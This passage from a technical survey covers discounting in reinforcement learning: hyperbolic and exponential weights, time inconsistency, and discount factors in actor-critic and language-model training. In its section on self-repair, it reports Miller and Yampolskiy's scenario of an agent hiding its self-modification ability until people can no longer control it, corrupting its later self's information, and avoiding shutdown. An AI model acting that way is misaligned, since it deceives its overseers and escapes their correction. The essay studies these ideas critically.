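Here t is the first step from which the remaining rewards can be worth at most ε by the original weights.

If γ = 0.99 and rounding alters each weight by up to one part in 100 million, the changes add up to at most about 0.0002, out of a total available value of about 100. The theorem also covers programs that plan with exponential discounting but ignore everything beyond N steps. With γ = 0.9 and N = 50, the regret is at most about 0.05 out of 9.

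For the agent with the undiscounted two-step window, each Δₖ is 1, because one date enters the window at full weight on every step. The bound is 2 and the actual regret is 2/3, the reward the agent first planned to collect. Lattimore and Hutter also construct environments in which the regret is almost as large as the bound, so the bound can't be tightened much in general.

We have to put the weights on a common scale to apply the bound sensibly. If we write an exponential agent's weights as γ^(t−k), we rescale them at every step, and each Δₖ equals 1 even though the agent never changes its plans. If we write them as γᵗ, every Δₖ is zero. Scaling doesn't affect the agent's choices, so we can use whichever scale gives the lowest bound.

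The theorem's bound uses only the agent's original weights for losses. If an agent starts with γ = 0.99 and its discount factor changes completely after 1,000 steps, the regret at step 1 is at most about 0.004, even though its behaviour after the change may be entirely different from what it planned. As with the ε-optimiser that turned bad after 66 steps, a loss that is negligible at the start can be very large for anyone present when it happens.

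### Hyperbolic weights from an uncertain risk

Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the hazard rate can produce a hyperbolic discount function, so such a function need not be a quirk of psychology. The hazard rate, λ, is the risk per unit of time that the agent will stop or that its reward will disappear. If λ is known and constant, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which gives the exponential discounting described earlier, with γ = e^(−λ).

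Now suppose the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. To find the probability of survival, we average e^(−λt) over all possible hazard rates:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+kt)

The average is hyperbolic because dangerous worlds account for less of it as the delay grows. An agent is unlikely to survive for long in a dangerous world, so nearly all of its chance of reaching a distant date comes from the possibility that its world is safe.

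*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* gives the discount functions that result from several such beliefs. For an average hazard rate of 0.05 per step, they produce these weights:

| Delay (steps) | Hazard known to be 0.05 | Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.1 | Exponential belief with mean 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
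| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Averaging several people's discount functions raises long-term weights in the same way.

The paper tests the idea in a small environment called Pathworld, where an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. Each episode has a hidden hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ tested.

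Agents can differ much less in reward than in the accuracy of their estimates. By the paper's formulas, paths 4 and 5 tie for the best expected reward, 2.22. An agent with γ = 0.975 picks one of them despite its poor estimates. An agent that treated the average hazard as certain, with γ of about 0.95, would choose path 3 and get 2.07. In a further test on 19 Atari games, the hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent on 14. But an agent that learned values for many discount factors and then acted on an exponential one did about as well, so the hyperbolic weighting doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

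### Why an agent that learns from survival need not reverse

The agent in Pathworld makes only one decision per episode, so it cannot change its mind. An agent that makes further decisions along the way also has new evidence, because its survival so far suggests that the hazard is low.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) works out how such an agent should update its beliefs. If its belief about the hazard rate is exponential with mean k, surviving for s steps lowers the expected hazard from k to k/(1+ks). A reward t steps later then has weight (1+ks)/(1+k(s+t)), which is the original weight for that date divided by the original weight for the present date. The new weights are proportional to the old ones, so the agent is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

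Suppose the agent choosing between 16 and 30 discounts only because the offer might disappear, with k = 1 per day. On Monday its weights for Tuesday and Wednesday are 1/2 and 1/3. If the offer is still open on Tuesday, an agent that updates its beliefs gives Wednesday a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2. The 30 is then worth 20, so the agent waits as planned.

| What the agent assumes about the hazard | Monday: value of 16 and of 30 | Tuesday: value of 16 and of 30 |
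|---|---|---|
| One hazard rate, and survival teaches it nothing | 8 and 10 | 16 and 15 |
| One hazard rate, and it learns from survival | 8 and 10 | 16 and 20 |
| A new, independent hazard rate every day | 8 and 7.5 | 16 and 15 |

The last row covers a world in which the risk is new each day. The chance of surviving each day is then 1/2, whatever happened before, so the agent should discount exponentially with γ = 0.5. It always plans to take the 16, and it does. Only the agent in the first row changes its plan, and its beliefs fit neither world. When it looks ahead, it assumes that the hazard rate will persist, but every morning it ignores the evidence from the day before.

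Halevy proves a more general version. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly is time-consistent only if its pure time preference is exponential, but the risk of death or disappearance can change over time in any way. The agent will discount less steeply at long delays whenever the risk it perceives falls over time. Perceived risk can fall even if everyone's risk of dying rises with age, as long as people learn quickly enough from their own survival that they are less frail than they feared.

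Halevy also gives the example of promises that are not always kept. Suppose 20 per cent of promises are worthless and the agent has no other reason to discount. It prefers $100 today to a promise of $110 in a month, which is worth $88. It also prefers $110 in 13 months to $100 in 12 months, because both depend on the same promise and so are worth $88 and $80. If the $100 is available after 12 months, the agent knows that the promise was good, so it still prefers to wait for the $110.

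Experimenters who ask people about near and distant rewards on a single day can't tell whether those people would later reverse their choices. Halevy says that every experiment he knew of took place at a single point in time.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, observe that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" both for answering differently about near and distant rewards and for changing one's mind about the same rewards as they approach. Sozou's model explains the different answers, but Dasgupta and Maskin argue that it predicts the opposite of the change of mind, because a survivor expects less risk and should become more determined to wait. Their argument goes slightly too far, because the survivor discounts the next day less but still ranks the two rewards the same way (8 is to 10 as 16 is to 20).

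Their own explanation is that rewards sometimes arrive early. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush that should ripen on day 5 or a blackberry bush that should ripen on day 10. The raspberries are worth 8 and the blackberries 10. Seen from the start, each crop has about an 8 per cent chance per day of ripening early, and other birds may eat the fruit at a hazard rate of 0.1 per day. At the start, the expected value is about 5.8 for the blackberries and 5.4 for the raspberries, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened by day 4, the expected value is about 6.9 for the blackberries and 7.3 for the raspberries, so the bird should switch.

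The bird could have planned this switch from the beginning, as a response to learning that the berries had not ripened early, so it only looks like a preference reversal. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution may have turned such switches into urges. An animal with these urges would make mistakes when rewards arrive on fixed dates, because it would still switch even though it had learned nothing from the passing days.

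## What an agent does when it expects to disagree with itself later

An agent may or may not foresee that it will change its plans. On Monday, the agent that weights rewards by 1/(1+t) plans to wait until Wednesday for a reward of 30, but on Tuesday it takes 16 instead. Economists call the agent naive if on Monday it expects to keep to its plan. A sophisticated agent has the same weights, but it predicts on Monday that it will take the 16 and chooses Monday's actions accordingly. The distinction goes back to Strotz's 1955 paper. Pollak developed it in 1968, and O'Donoghue and Rabin developed it further in 1999.

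Miller and Yampolskiy illustrate the difference between naive and sophisticated planning with someone who would rather play video games today and clean their room tomorrow. A naive person makes the same plan every day, so the room stays dirty. A sophisticated person might clean half the room today, or promise a roommate $1,000 if they don't clean it tomorrow. On Monday, a sophisticated agent values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8, so it would pay up to 2 for a device that forced it to wait for the 30. A naive agent would pay nothing, because it sees no need for the device.

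Without such a device, foresight can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the agent can collect only one reward: 10 today, 18 tomorrow, 34 on the third day or 66 on the fourth. The naive agent plans to wait for the 66, which is worth 16.5 today. It still plans this on the second day, but on the third it takes the 34, because the 66 a day later is then worth only 33. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would take the 34 on the third day. On the second day, waiting for the 34 would be worth only 17, so it would take the 18. Today that 18 is worth only 9, so the agent takes the 10. The naive agent does better even by today's weights, because 34 on the third day is worth 11.3.

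### Later selves as players in a game

Lattimore and Hutter treat the sophisticated agent's problem as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses the action at its own step and judges all the remaining rewards by its own weights. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player in any situation, including those the policy never reaches, could do better by changing its own action while the others kept to the policy. If the game has a last step, backward induction finds an equilibrium by working out what the last player would do, then the player before it, and so on back to the first.

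In one example, the first player weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2, while the second player weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. The first player can stop and collect 4, or collect 1 and go on. If it goes on, the second player can collect either 3 at step 2, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

| Course of action | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first player | Value to the second player |
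|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then take the 3 immediately | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first player would most like to go on and have the second player wait, but the second player would take the 3 immediately. Going on is therefore worth 5 to the first player, so it stops and gets a sure 8. A naive agent would go on, hoping for 9, and end up with 5. The first player would give up as much as 1 unit of value to bind the second player to waiting.

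A sophisticated agent's choice can depend on an option it never takes. Suppose the second player's immediate reward is 1 instead of 3. The second player then prefers to wait, so the first player goes on and gets its 9. The rewards for stopping and for waiting are the same in both versions, so an agent that maximised reward under one fixed set of weights would rank those two options the same way each time. Lattimore and Hutter combine the two versions in a single random environment to prove that no fixed set of weights can reproduce every equilibrium policy.

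### Why an equilibrium exists, and why several can exist

Backward induction starts from the last step, and an agent that may run forever doesn't have one. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists anyway. They assume that there are finitely many actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the discounted value of distant rewards shrinks to zero.

Their proof sets all rewards after some step T to zero and finds an equilibrium of this shortened game by backward induction. Repeating this for larger and larger T gives an infinite list of policies. Each step allows only finitely many choices, so infinitely many policies on the list must make the same choices at step 1. Infinitely many of those must also make the same choices at step 2, and so on. These shared choices define a limiting policy. If some player could gain by departing from it, that player could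 also gain by the same departure in a shortened game with a late enough cut-off. This is impossible because each policy on the list is an equilibrium of its shortened game, so the limiting policy is an equilibrium of the full game.

The agent with the two-step window from the last section can stop for a reward of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. If rewards end after step T, the player at step T stops, because nothing comes later. The player before it moves on, because the next reward is larger. The player before that one stops, because otherwise it would get nothing within its window. Players therefore stop at every second step, counting back from T. The pattern depends on whether T is odd or even, and these two patterns are the only equilibria of the endless game.

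The agent collects 1/2 at the first step if players stop at odd steps, and 2/3 at the second step if they stop at even steps. Both are better than the result for the naive agent, which moves on forever and earns nothing. Lattimore and Hutter say that the first player can choose the pattern because it moves first, and that it would do best to choose even steps.

But the player at step 2 can reason in the same way, and would rather switch to the pattern in which the next player stops for 3/4. If every player picks the equilibrium that suits it best, they all move on and the agent again earns nothing. A sophisticated agent therefore needs a way to stick to one equilibrium, even though its original problem was that it couldn't stick to a plan. Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how players settle on an equilibrium surprisingly understudied, and see it as another reason to use time-consistent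 weights.

### Predicting a change in the discount factor

Gan and colleagues apply the same kind of game to an agent whose discount factor varies over time. In one example, the first player has γ = 0.1 and every later player has γ = 0.8. An agent that always had γ = 0.1 would stay in the starting state, and one that always had γ = 0.8 would move to a second state. The first player instead takes a reward of 4 and goes to a third state that gives a reward of 3 per step forever, because it can predict that if it stayed, the next player would move to the second state, which gives no reward at first.

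Lattimore and Hutter's proof doesn't show how to find an equilibrium. Gan and colleagues give a procedure for discount factors that converge to a limit. Unless two policies tie at the limit, the factor eventually stays within a range where one policy is best. From the step T at which this happens, every player can use that policy. The procedure fixes the policy from T onwards, then works backwards from step T−1, using each player's own discount factor to value later rewards.

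Gan and colleagues prove that finding the first action of an equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, so in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This holds even if γ is constant until step T and zero afterwards. A T of one billion takes only 30 binary digits to write down, but the procedure may have to work through a billion steps.

Gan and colleagues derive this hardness result from ordinary planning with a constant discount factor and a fixed deadline T, which is already EXPTIME-hard when T can be very large. So the disagreement between players isn't the main source of the difficulty. The problem is manageable when T is small.

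They also study approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its own action. These exist even if the limit falls on a tie, and the time needed to find one depends on how quickly the discount factor settles. Ignoring rewards in the far future doesn't make the problem finite, because each player's rewards depend on later players' choices, which depend in turn on the choices of players later still.

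### Fixing the weights to a date

An agent that can rewrite itself has a simpler option, which is to measure delay from a set date, as mentioned earlier. Miller and Yampolskiy's version replaces the weight 1/(1+t) with:

1/(1+t+m)

Here t is the delay from the present and m is the time since the agent made the change. (Over an unlimited life these weights add up to infinity, so the agent needs a finite lifetime or slightly steeper weights.)

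A consistent agent preserves its goals by leaving its utility function alone, but this agent has to change its formula to keep Monday's goals.

The repair preserves the weights the agent has on the day it makes the change, but it doesn't make the agent's discounting exponential. The repaired agent multiplies a reward's weight by 1/2 for a one-day delay on the first day, by 10/11 nine days later and by 100/101 after 99 days. It becomes more patient with age, whereas the unrepaired agent uses 1/2 every day. The repair also doesn't bring the agent closer to the designers' γ*. An agent that waits until Tuesday to repair itself fixes weights of 1 for Tuesday and 1/2 for Wednesday, so it takes the 16.

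Miller and Yampolskiy also describe an agent that controls its later self without changing its utility function. The agent might reduce the later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information it receives. The later self would know what its predecessor wanted and that its predecessor was better at making decisions, so it might follow the old plan to avoid a serious mistake. This strategy fails if the agent can't foresee the situations its later self will face, and Miller and Yampolskiy warn that a weakened agent may make poor decisions.

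An agent that can easily repair its discount weights has little reason to weaken itself. But designers might prevent changes to the utility function as a safeguard. If that function discounts by 1/(1+t), the safeguard also preserves the inconsistency and leaves the agent with only cruder ways to control its later choices, such as weakening itself.

### Reasons to put off the repair

Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an agent might not repair itself, at least initially. It may be unable to change its utility function, be unwilling to, or have other ways to control its later choices. It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until people can no longer control it. It may also have more urgent things to do. In their example, an agent in an intelligence explosion would permanently lose access to some of the universe's resources with every nanosecond it spent on the repair. The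 last reason concerns relativity.

The argument about nanoseconds works if the agent discounts on a human timescale. If t is in days, waiting a nanosecond changes the relative weights of future dates by no more than about one part in 10¹⁴. By Lattimore and Hutter's bound on the loss from small inconsistencies, the agent would lose a similarly small share of the available value. But if t is in nanoseconds, waiting a nanosecond changes the weights as much as waiting a day does when t is in days, which is enough to reverse a plan.

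Hiding could take much longer, and the agent may not carry out its plan to repair itself. On Monday, it might plan to hide until Friday and then restore Monday's weights, but on Friday it will prefer to fix Friday's weights. If it can't bind itself to the original plan, it loses Monday's weights permanently. Hiding could still be worthwhile if an early repair would lead people to shut the agent down, but Miller and Yampolskiy don't compare this benefit with the cost.

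The agent might also procrastinate. If the repair has a cost c, that cost is only c/2 by today's weights if the agent does the repair tomorrow. A naive agent therefore puts it off whenever it expects to lose less than c/2 from one more day's delay, and it may do so every day, like the person with the dirty room. Miller and Yampolskiy don't discuss this possibility, which doesn't require a plan to deceive people or an intelligence explosion.

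Relativity matters because the repair depends on measuring elapsed time. If an agent sends a copy of itself to another solar system at high speed, less time passes for the copy. When the copy returns, the two may prefer different trade-offs even though they started with the same preferences.

Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an agent's utility function emerged unpredictably, it would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. This argument is weak, because we can't learn much about which functions training tends to produce by counting the possible ones. They advise programmers who can choose an agent's preferences to make them time-consistent.

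### A test on 50 Atari games

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) tested a learning agent that fixes its discount weights at the start of each game. The agent learns how good each action is under ten constant discount factors, then combines the estimates to approximate the weights 1/(1+0.05t). This method comes from *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, but the agent in that paper combines the estimates in the same proportions at every step, as if the game had just begun.

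Moghimi and colleagues instead multiply each factor's share by γᵗ after t steps and rescale the shares to add up to 1. This keeps the weights of future rewards in the same proportions to one another as at the start, as Miller and Yampolskiy's repair does. With exact weights, the agent's discount factor for the next step would be 0.952 at the start, 0.992 after 100 steps and 0.999 after 1,000.

Each agent trained three times on each of 50 Atari games, for 40 million frames instead of the standard 200 million. The 50 games exclude some particularly hard ones, including *Skiing* and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

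| Baseline | Receives the time step as input? | Games in which the consistent agent scored higher | Median improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic weights that restart at every step | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| The same, with the time step added | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| A single factor of 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Ten factors, acting on the largest | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

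The consistent agent also receives the time step, so the second baseline gives the fairest comparison. The gap is smaller against this baseline, which suggests that part of the advantage over the first baseline comes from knowing the time. If the two agents were evenly matched, the consistent one would win 33 or more of 50 games less than 2 per cent of the time, so the remaining advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

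The remaining advantage might not come from consistency itself. The scores are total rewards per game, with large rewards clipped, while both hyperbolic agents try to maximise a discounted total. The consistent agent also becomes more patient as the game goes on, and the inconsistent ones don't, so it may score higher because it looks further ahead rather than because it keeps to its plan. The agent that acts on the largest factor provides some evidence against this explanation, because it looks far ahead from the start and still usually scores lower. However, it doesn't receive the time as an input, which could also explain its lower scores.

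Moghimi and colleagues also report "preference reversals" in a simulated investor who can pay for a goal worth 1,000 halfway through or one worth 2,000 at the end. Over 30 periods, a risk-neutral investor chose the early goal in about 44 per cent of runs with hyperbolic weights and 28 per cent with γ = 0.99. The difference shows greater impatience, not a reversal, because the investor's weights stay fixed from the start. Hyperbolic weighting favours the early goal more because its weight at the end is 70 per cent of the weight halfway through, compared with 86 per cent for γ = 0.99.

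### Whether time inconsistency is irrational

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent can be time-inconsistent and still be rational. By economists' usual definition, a rational agent has complete and transitive preferences and chooses what it most prefers. An agent can meet this definition on both Monday and Tuesday even if its preferences change in between. They compare the agent's earlier and later selves to two people, who can disagree without either being irrational.

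A common objection is that others can exploit such an agent. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives the example of Alice, who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 units on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2. On Monday, she can give up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, she can give up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. She accepts both trades and ends up with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

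| Monday's offer | Tuesday's offer | Units on Wednesday and Thursday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Refuse | 40 and 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 60 and 60 | 108 | 72 |
| Accept | Accept | 50 and 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Refuse | Accept | 70 and 20 | 86 | 74 |

Ahmed says that Alice would accept both offers even if she knew they were coming. This is true if the second offer comes whatever she does on Monday. She will accept it in either case, so on Monday she is choosing between outcomes worth 90 and 86. But if she gets the second offer only if she accepts the first, a sophisticated Alice refuses the first and keeps her original 108. She can also avoid the loss by committing on Monday to refuse Tuesday's offer.

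Even if exploitation shows that inconsistency is irrational, it doesn't follow that everyone should discount exponentially. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender uses Halevy's result that any two of time consistency, stationarity and invariance imply the third. An agent's preferences are stationary if, at any one time, adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which one it prefers. They are invariant if the agent treats the same delays in the same way on every date. Time consistency therefore implies stationarity, which exponential discounting requires, only if the agent's preferences are also invariant.

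| Agent | Stationary? | Invariant? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant γ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic weights measured from the present | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic weights fixed to a date | No | No | Yes |
| A new γ at each step | Yes | No | No |

The threat of exploitation gives an agent a reason to be consistent, but the repaired hyperbolic agent already is. An argument that agents should discount exponentially requires a defence of invariance as well. Callender thinks the best defence is that a date is not in itself a reason to care more or less about an outcome, a view he finds in Sidgwick and Rawls. His *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023) derives stationarity from two premises about treating times neutrally.

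In the earlier paper, Callender rejects both halves of the argument. Someone can exploit Alice only if they know when she will change her mind and at what prices, and people rarely meet anyone who knows this about them. People's tastes also change for good reasons. It would be strange to buy a bright orange car just because you wanted one ten years ago. As for invariance, time brings ageing and other changes that do matter. Callender thinks we would learn little about how real people should choose from preferences stripped of all such influences.

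Both of Callender's objections to consistency seem weaker for an artificial agent. Anyone with a copy of the program can test it to find out when it will reverse a plan. A hyperbolic agent can also reverse a plan without any change in its tastes, just because a day has passed. Callender accepts that exponential discounting is the right policy when little else changes, as when someone sets an alarm for the next morning.

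Greene, in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees that if discounting is rationally permissible at all, non-exponential discounting is too. But Greene argues that the standard should be no discounting (γ = 1). By that standard, Alice's weights are wrong on both Monday and Tuesday, and locking in either day's weights would make the error permanent.

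## Training with one discount factor and judging by another

People often score trained agents without discounting, as Greene recommends. A simulated robot's score is usually the plain sum of its rewards over an episode, a run with a definite end. But the algorithm that trains the robot usually does discount. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) gives typical numbers for robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Training uses γ = 0.99, with an effective horizon of 100 steps, while the score covers 1,000 steps.

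Tang and colleagues found that training with γ = 0.999, the obvious remedy, generally made the robots perform worse. One likely reason is noise. If each reward varies randomly around its mean with a standard deviation of 1, the discounted total has a standard deviation of 1/√(1−γ²), which is about 2.3 at γ = 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and 22.4 at 0.999. More noise makes the effect of a single action harder to detect. Designers who want a high undiscounted score may therefore do better by training for a discounted one.

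### The missing γᵗ

Many of these robots learn through an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. After the agent takes action Aₜ in state Sₜ, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters by:

α × γᵗ × q(Sₜ, Aₜ) × ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)

The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. The critic's estimate, q, scales the update in that direction, and α is a small step size. The term γᵗ appears because the objective is discounted reward from the start of the episode, so an improvement at step t is worth only γᵗ times as much as the same improvement at the start.

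In theory, the same discount factor belongs in both γᵗ and q. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that most implementations leave out γᵗ but keep a discounted critic. Every decision then counts equally, but the critic still values each one mainly by its near-term results. At the fork that comes back every ten steps, a critic with γ = 0.87 rates the steady branch higher each time. Leaving out γᵗ makes the hundredth fork affect the policy as much as the first, but it doesn't change that rating.

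It is therefore hard to say which objective these algorithms pursue. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Nota and Thomas that the shortened update is not the gradient of any fixed objective. Nota and Thomas also constructed a case where the update produces a policy that scores poorly on both discounted and undiscounted reward.

Tang and colleagues offer a reason why it often works anyway. If V(s) is the value of state s at factor γ, the expected undiscounted total from the start is the expected value of:

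V(s₀) + (1−γ) × [V(s₁) + V(s₂) + V(s₃) + …]

A reward three steps after the start, for example, has weight γ³ in the first term and (1−γ)(γ² + γ + 1) = 1 − γ³ in the rest, which adds up to 1. A change of policy affects this total by changing the discounted value of each state and by changing which states the agent visits. The shortened update includes only the first effect, so it is one part of the gradient of the undiscounted total. The agent gets almost no credit for an action that reduces reward now and leads to better states long after the critic's horizon.

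### Why a discounted critic helps

Zhang and colleagues tested these choices on MuJoCo robots with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an actor-critic algorithm, and averaged 30 runs for each setting. They first scored the robots by undiscounted reward and gave the critic a factor of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. The best factor was always below 1, and a factor of 1 usually reduced the score.

Noise explained only part of this. A critic that learns from one step at a time has less noisy targets, but it still did better with γ below 1. Zhang and colleagues then gave the critic extra sampled transitions to average over, which should help if noise is the problem. At γ = 1 the extra samples significantly reduced performance in four of six tasks, while at γ = 0.99 they generally did not. The samples led to states the critic had not trained on, so its estimates for unfamiliar states were probably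 worse at γ = 1.

In a further test, the critic predicted undiscounted reward over the next H steps. When the network learned only horizons up to H, the best H was usually shorter than the full episode. When it learned all 1,024 horizons regardless of H, H = 1,024 was almost always among the best. Zhang and colleagues conclude that long horizons can make it harder for a network to learn useful internal features.

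The experiments also covered the case where the designer wants discounted reward. Even by that measure, the usual version without γᵗ beat the theoretically correct one in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. A third version used γᵗ for the control policy but let later steps help train the network layers beneath it. It improved on the correct version in all eight cases and roughly matched the usual one in five of them, so later steps seem to help mainly by training the network to learn features that are useful throughout the episode.

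That benefit depends on later steps resembling earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward once γᵗ fell below 0.05, which happens after 59 steps at γ = 0.95. The usual version then learned from these later steps, which hardly counted towards its score and rewarded the opposite behaviour. It lost by a large margin in 10 of 12 cases.

### A lower factor when data are scarce

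The bounds for wrong beliefs already suggested that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better with a discount factor that is somewhat too low. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues argued this in 2015 for agents that have little data to learn from. A shorter horizon biases the agent towards early rewards but makes its choices depend less on chance patterns in the data, a kind of trade-off that statisticians call regularisation.

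Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, made the comparison exact for a common way of training critics. The standard update moves the estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. They prove that using γ instead of a higher factor γ* produces the same estimates as using γ* with an added penalty:

λV(s)², where λ = (γ* − γ)/(2γ)

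The designers must also multiply the rewards by γ*/γ and the learning rate by γ/γ*. For γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.99, λ is 0.05 and the rewards are 10 per cent larger. The penalty pulls every estimate towards zero, which limits the overestimate when a state has a few lucky samples.

The equivalence also works in reverse, although the paper doesn't draw this conclusion. If designers set γ = 0.99 and add a penalty of 0.05V(s)² for some other reason, the critic's estimates converge to those it would learn with a discount factor of 0.99/1.1 = 0.9, apart from a change of scale. The agent's effective horizon falls from 100 steps to 10, even though γ is still 0.99 in the code.

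Amit and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random environments, each a grid of 16 squares, with 0.99 as the correct factor. A lower training factor gave clearly better estimates when data were scarce. It helped most when the data covered the squares evenly, and when the agent had to move around for a long time before its path was representative of the grid. They also tested MuJoCo robots, scored by undiscounted reward. Factors of around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower factors generally worked better with fewer steps.

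They also tried a standard penalty on the size of the network's weights. On the grids, it helped about as much as a lower discount factor, and on the robots it sometimes helped more and sometimes less. Designers with little data can therefore regularise an agent without training it with a lower discount factor.

### Building a long horizon from a short one

Tang and colleagues looked for a compromise between a low factor γ that is easy to learn with and a higher one, γ′, that is closer to what designers want. They write the value at γ′ as a series:

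V_γ′ = V_γ + (γ′ − γ) D V_γ + (γ′ − γ)² D² V_γ + …

Here D takes the expected discounted sum, at factor γ, over all the states that follow. If an agent gets 1 on every step, its value is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ′ = 0.99. One term of the series gives 10, two give 19 and three give 27.1, and it takes 22 terms to pass 90. Each added term multiplies the remaining error by (γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ), which is 0.9 here. But an agent has to estimate every term from noisy experience, so extra terms eventually add more error than they remove.

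In robot tests, Tang and colleagues mixed a small amount of the two-term version into PPO. This mixture generally did better than ordinary PPO with a discount factor of either 0.99 or 0.999, but each result came from only five runs and depended on careful tuning of the mixture.

Stopping the series early makes the discounting non-exponential, which the paper doesn't discuss. With two terms, a reward t steps away has weight 0.9ᵗ × (1 + 0.1t), which falls by 1 per cent over the first step and by nearly 10 per cent per step at long delays. By Strotz's result, an agent that planned with these weights would reverse some of its plans.

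### Language models and the return to γ = 1

Researchers developed these methods for critics that must estimate rewards far ahead, but much recent training of language models uses no critic. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a model makes several attempts at the same task, and a checker typically gives each one a score of 0 or 1. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above the group's average. Every attempt ends, so the total reward is finite without discounting, and no critic has to estimate distant rewards.

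According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1, and researchers rarely try other values. *EPO* (2025), for example, trains agents on two sets of text-based tasks, ALFWorld and SciWorld, with γ = 1 and a single reward of 0 or 1 on the last turn.

Steps in this setting can be too short for an ordinary γ. If a step is one token (a word or part of a word), a γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of only 100 tokens. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) explain in *GEM* that researchers who treat each token as an action tend to use γ = 1 because episodes run to thousands of tokens. Those who apply GRPO to a multi-turn conversation often treat the whole conversation as one action, which also fixes γ at 1.

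Training with γ = 1 still doesn't give equal weight to the whole future, because nothing counts after the episode ends, as with the fixed end date described earlier. A coding agent that passes every test but leaves a fault that appears a month later gets the same training reward as one that writes sound code. If designers care about what happens in that month, the training objective still doesn't match theirs, and raising γ can't fix the mismatch.

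### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Some researchers now discount on purpose to get shorter answers. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of tokens the model uses for reasoning. They show that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers. This is a form of Blackwell optimality within the set of policies the model can represent.

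With a lower γ, the bias towards early success described earlier returns, and γ may need to be very close to 1 to avoid it. For example, one way of reasoning might be right 90 per cent of the time and take 500 tokens, while another is right 88 per cent of the time and takes 200. The more accurate one has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.999925.

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO and tested them on mathematics problems. These are some of their results:

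| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens without discounting | Tokens with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

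The researchers chose the γ that shortened answers most without lowering accuracy in training, so the table shows what careful tuning can achieve. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could make them less accurate. Discounting the whole response, including the final answer, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

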